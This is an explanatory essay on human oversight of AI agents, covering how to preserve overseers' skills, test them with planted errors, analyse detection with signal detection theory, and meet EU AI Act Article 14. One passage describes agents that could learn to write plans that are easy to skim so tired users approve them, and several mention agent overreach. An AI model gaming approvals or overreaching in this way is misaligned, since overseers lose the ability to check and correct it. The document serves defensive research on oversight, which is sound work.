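Engelbart's idea of augmentation leads to a different policy of keeping the overseer's judgement as part of the job, so that less is needed to restore it later. The employee writes a definition of "inactive" rather than approving one, and the agent immediately shows which accounts it covers and which look doubtful. When the employee changes the definition, the list updates. The agent still does all the searching, archiving and drafting, while the employee keeps using the knowledge that oversight depends on.

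This policy has support, since skilled programmers caught more silent errors and people are more likely to keep a skill they use. But no study described here has shown that overseers who follow it catch more of an agent's errors. Following it also takes longer than clicking "approve", and a person can write a bad definition, such as one that counts only logins.

Making everything easy to see may also mean that overseers learn less. Bainbridge noted that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, and wondered how much operators would learn from a display that required no thought. An employee who always finds the paying customers at the top of the list may never learn to look for them. The clear display is still better for real work, because a customer shouldn't receive a wrong email for the sake of someone's training, but the weekly practice should use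 the harder version.

### How much effort to ask for

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because relying on an agent gradually weakens the abilities needed to check it. It adds that the agent could also become harder to check. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. The paper answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the work is under way.

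The general argument is plausible, but the evidence about agents is still limited. The best measurements of lost skill come from doctors and pilots, and the silent-error study followed people for only one session. Settling the question would take a study that tracks both practice and unaided detection over time, as Gan and Gan propose.

A common reply is that forcing overseers to put in effort defeats the purpose of delegation. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their value if people have to review every action, and Dissanayake and colleagues also reject exhaustive review. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. On this view, designers should save the overseer's limited attention for a few decisions.

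*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also treats expert attention as scarce and recommends limits that reduce the number of approvals, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. The remaining difficulty is that asking people fewer questions protects their attention but gives them less practice at answering. More approvals would not solve this, since people can click through them without learning anything. People therefore need time to practice away from live approvals.

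For the customer-accounts job, this could mean one demanding decision before the emails go out and a short weekly exercise done without the agent. The company also has to give the employee time for both and the authority to delay the emails. Passi and Singh warn that overseers without such support can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. If a manager counts closed accounts per hour, the employee has a good reason to approve the list quickly, even if the screen presents it well.

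## Testing whether people catch errors

A manager who counts closed accounts per hour learns how fast the employee approves the agent's work, but not how many of the approvals are wrong. Approval rates don't show this either, because careful and careless overseers can approve equally often. Satisfaction can even be higher when people catch fewer errors, as it was in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Feeling in control is also a poor guide to how well people oversee an agent. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people with their own rules felt about as much in control as the others but blocked less overreach.

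To test whether people catch errors, a designer has to know which of the agent's actions were wrong. In ordinary work, nobody knows this before a customer complains, and they may not know even afterward. The usual solution is to plant known errors in the agent's work and record what the overseer does.

### What to measure

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where researchers proposed measuring oversight at several levels, from the overseer's mental load to the AI's performance with and without supervision. Six measures cover most of what an interface designer needs. The table assumes a test with forty paying customers deliberately placed on the list of inactive accounts.

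| Measure | How to calculate it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of planted errors that the employee refuses or corrects | Rubber-stamping |
| False refusals | Share of correct requests that the employee refuses | Catching errors only by refusing a lot |
| Time | Minutes per decision, separately for right and wrong requests | Checks that take too long for daily use |
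| Confidence when wrong | Average confidence among people who approved a planted error | A display that reassures people without informing them |
| Decline over a session | Detection rate for errors planted early, minus the rate for errors planted late | Habituation or fatigue |
| Quality of the correction | Whether the employee removes the forty customers and keeps the other 1,160 | Noticing a problem but fixing the wrong thing |

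Reporting these measures side by side is better than merging them into one score. Yan kept the share of overreach blocked separate from the share of necessary actions completed, because a system can block more overreach just by blocking more of everything.

To measure whether people catch fewer errors as they review more prompts, a test must randomize when the error appears. Otherwise, the people who see it late may be mostly those who click quickly, as may have happened in Anthropic's experiment. A designer can avoid this by giving everyone 60 prompts and randomly placing the planted error fifth or fifty-fifth.

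### Separating judgement from readiness to refuse

Signal detection theory explains why the detection rate means little without the rate of false refusals. The theory assumes that each request gives the overseer an impression of how dangerous it is. Dangerous requests give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The overseer refuses whenever the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of dangerous and ordinary requests, in standard deviations:

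**d′ = z(share of dangerous requests refused) − z(share of ordinary requests refused)**

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An overseer who refuses both kinds of request at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whether that rate is 5% or 95%.

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. These shares correspond to z values of −1.10 and −1.88, so sensitivity (d′) is −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78. People with this sensitivity can distinguish the two kinds of request slightly, but they strongly favour approval. If they moved their threshold to the midpoint between the two averages, they would catch about 65% of the dangerous commands but also refuse 35% of the ordinary ones. Telling them to be stricter would therefore make the agent almost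 unusable, and only making dangerous commands easier to distinguish from ordinary ones would help much.

The 0.8 is only illustrative, because the two rates come from different groups (paid testers and users working on their own projects) and some of the users' refusals were probably right. Yan's experiment measured both rates in the same people. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused 59.6% of overreaching actions and 5.9% of necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

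The same calculation helps to explain a detection rate that falls during a session, as it did from about 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. Suppose they refused 3% of ordinary prompts at the start. What happened later depends on a figure that Anthropic did not publish:

| | Dangerous requests refused | Ordinary requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% (assumed) | 0.93 |
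| Late, if people became readier to approve | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |
| Late, if people became worse at telling requests apart | 5% | 3% | 0.24 |

In the second row, people judge requests as well as before, but a request has to seem more dangerous before they refuse it. Showing them fewer prompts or giving them a reason to expect errors might help. In the third row, people can barely tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones anymore, and they probably need a break or a better display. The detection rate is 5% in both rows, so a designer can't tell which remedy to try without recording false refusals.

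### Why rare errors are missed more often

Airport screeners and radiologists also search for things that are rarely there. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a problem Wolfe and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2005 with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which lowering the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people miss targets four times as often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern in a game, where players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

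Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target (their criterion) far more than their ability to tell targets from other items (their sensitivity). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a standardised effect of −1.80), but their sensitivity hardly changed (0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true effect on willingness may be smaller than this average.

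The best evidence from real work comes from a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). The researchers slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer.

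| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six laboratory readers. The averages imply that d′, a measure of how well readers distinguish cancers from normal cases, was about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a shift in willingness to report cancer may not explain the whole gap. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated in normal work, where the patients seemed real, which would have narrowed the gap.

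People probably catch a larger share of an agent's errors in a test where half its answers are wrong, as in the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' 12-person studies, than they would with the same interface in an office where one action in 500 is wrong. This inference comes from experiments on scanning X-rays, which is a different task from reading permission prompts, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with agents.

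### Choosing errors to plant

The errors in the test should come from the company's own incidents and near misses, and should include silent errors. Before the test, a few colleagues should look for each error with all the records and no time limit. If none of them can find it, the records probably don't contain enough to expose it, and overseers shouldn't lose marks for missing it.

A planted error also has to look like the agent's own work. Airports have struggled for years with the same problem in threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from their own airport. About 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying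 on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inserted in baggage. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the false threats, but they may have caught some of them because the images looked fake.

The safest approach is to change one detail in real work. In the customer-accounts job, the agent can prepare a real list, and the tester can then add a few paying customers to it. A sudden request to delete the whole database would be easier to plant, but also easier to recognise as a test.

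The test also needs requests that look odd but are correct, such as archiving the account of a well-known company that has closed. They have the same role as Evans and colleagues' healthy cases. Without them, an overseer could get a perfect score by refusing anything unusual.

### Setting how often they appear

In daily work, planted errors can be almost as rare as real ones. If an overseer answers 40 prompts a day and sees one planted error every ten working days, that is one error in 400 prompts. A laboratory session can't match this, because few people will answer 400 prompts in one sitting. One planted error in 60 prompts is a reasonable compromise, as long as the designer reports that frequency with the result.

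Frequent planted errors also change the detection rate they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In the last of four experiments, adding extra displays that always contained a target raised the share of targets people found in the other displays from 68.7% to 74.4%. Most of the gain was for the letter that appeared in 80% of the extra displays, whose detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other letter's rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could have been chance.

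A company might therefore want to plant errors frequently to train employees, but it can't then use the results to predict how well they will catch errors in ordinary work. If every planted error is a wrong recipient, employees may get better at checking recipients but not amounts. The benefit is also uncertain outside simple letter displays. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms.

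### Keeping the test harmless and fair

A program outside the agent should block every planted action, even if the overseer approves it. Evans and colleagues gave their planted cases fictitious names and numbers and kept them out of the official records.

Catching a planted error can also do harm, because an employee who finds a paying customer on the list might phone that customer or stop a real job. The software should reveal that the error was planted as soon as the employee gives a final refusal. The radiologists similarly learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report.

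After a person approves an action, the software should wait so that they can change their answer. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people can recover many of the rare targets they miss if they get a chance to correct their last answer. A tester who treats the first click as final will count accidental clicks as failures of judgement.

To compare two interfaces, the designer should assign people to them at random and use every planted error equally often in both. Errors vary widely in difficulty, as Dissanayake and colleagues' programming tasks did, so an interface that got the easier errors would look much better than it was. The designer should also choose the main measure and the rules for excluding participants before seeing any data, as Yan did.

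At the end of the test, the tester shows each person the planted errors and asks what they were looking at when they decided, and whether anything suggested that the errors were planted. If many people recognised them as planted, the detection rate is too high to be a reliable estimate of how often people catch real errors.

In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, feedback after every decision was associated with a larger shift towards reporting nothing, probably because it keeps confirming how rare targets are. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the planted displays, and recommend this because it shows people the targets they missed. An interface should therefore tell overseers when they miss a planted error, but not report "Correct, that was harmless" after each of 399 ordinary approvals.

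### Deceiving people at work

Planted errors involve some deception, since they work only if the overseer can't distinguish them from real ones. But the company doesn't have to hide the programme itself. All 14 radiologists in the study agreed in writing beforehand, the hospital's review board approved it, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Airport screeners also know that the software inserts false threats, and they find out immediately when they have caught one.

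Trust probably depends more on what the company does with the results. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they can return to work. An office that copied this rule would give its overseers a reason to refuse far too much, because someone who refuses everything catches every planted error. Any target for individuals has to include false refusals. It would be fairer to use the results to judge the interface first, and if most overseers miss the same planted error, the screen is the first thing to fix.

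Staff who know about the tests may also dismiss a real danger as a test. They should therefore follow the same procedure for every suspicious request, and only the software should announce that an error was planted. The company should publish the agent's real error rate separately, so that the planted errors don't make overseers think the agent is worse than it is.

According to research that Becker and colleagues cite, airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than those that didn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. Outsiders can't check how well the system performs now, because the performance data are classified.

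### How many people a test needs

Suppose the current prompt has a detection rate of 14% and the designer hopes that a new one will raise it to 30%. Each person meets one planted error and uses one of the two prompts. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a difference of this size if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of people needed for each prompt is

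**n = [1.96 × √(2 × m × (1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a × (1 − a) + b × (1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²**

where a is 0.14, b is 0.30 and m is their average, 0.22. This gives about 104 people per prompt, or 208 altogether.

With 12 people per prompt, the test would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of detecting the same improvement. That chance would reach 80% only if the new prompt raised the detection rate from 14% to about 68%. The 12-person studies of agent traces collected more data from each participant by using several wrong answers, but they were still far too small to detect a moderate gain.

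Planting four errors per person doesn't cut the number of people to a quarter, because a careful person tends to catch several and a careless one to miss several. The usual correction multiplies the number of planted errors by

**1 + (errors per person − 1) × correlation between one person's results**

If the correlation is 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The test then needs 166 planted errors per prompt, or 42 people with four errors each. Planting more errors per person reduces the number of people needed, but it also makes errors less rare and the test less realistic.

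False refusals are easier to measure because ordinary requests are plentiful. Distinguishing a 3% rate from a 6% rate takes about 750 ordinary requests per prompt, which 104 people can supply by answering eight each. The number needed is somewhat higher because one person's answers resemble each other.

Few companies have 208 overseers. A company with 20 would need about five months to collect 208 results if each person saw one planted error every two weeks, before any correction for repeated results from the same person. But a small test can still reveal a serious problem. If ten overseers each see one planted error and all miss it, the detection rate for errors of that kind is very unlikely to be above 26%, and the designer has good reason to change the interface without waiting for a larger study.

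### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These probably include an agent that filters job applications, but almost certainly not one that does the customer-accounts job.

According to the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, whose summary Langer and colleagues include, Article 14 requires oversight to reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight must suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It must happen while the system is in use, and the overseer must be able to intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output. The developer decides which measures to build in and which to leave to the company that uses the system. Article 26 requires that company to use competent, trained overseers and to give them authority and support.

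*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists the abilities that the Act expects of an overseer, including staying alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. The paper objects that such rules do little to address whether people can realistically exercise all these abilities at every decision.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), an amending law (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) extended the deadlines when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Once these appear in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows them will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties.

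A test with planted errors could support a claim of compliance by providing evidence for each ability:

| What overseers must be able to do | Evidence from a test |
|---|---|
| Notice anomalies | Detection rate and false refusals |
| Stay aware of automation bias | How often people accept a wrong suggestion, compared with how often they make the same mistake without seeing it |
| Interpret the output | Whether people can explain what will happen if they approve |
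| Override or reverse a result | Quality of the correction |
| Stop the system | Time from the first visible sign of an error to a confirmed stop |

The comparison for automation bias is the most useful of these because it can show whether being aware that AI makes mistakes affects overseers' decisions. If wrong suggestions worsened overseers' performance as much as they did in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, that would be strong evidence that any awareness they had was not affecting their decisions, even if their company showed them a banner reading "AI can make mistakes" and claimed they were aware of the problem.

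The developer can run such a test on typical users before selling the system, but the company using it needs results from its own staff working under their usual workload and deadlines. The company should repeat the test when the agent or the interface changes.

Passing a test wouldn't prove that a company complies with the Act, because the Act sets no minimum detection rate. The seminar's legal group concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement. Catching 60% of errors might be acceptable when the errors are wrongly archived accounts that the company can quickly restore, but not when each missed error means that a qualified applicant is never contacted. The company should therefore set its threshold and record its reasons before it sees the results.
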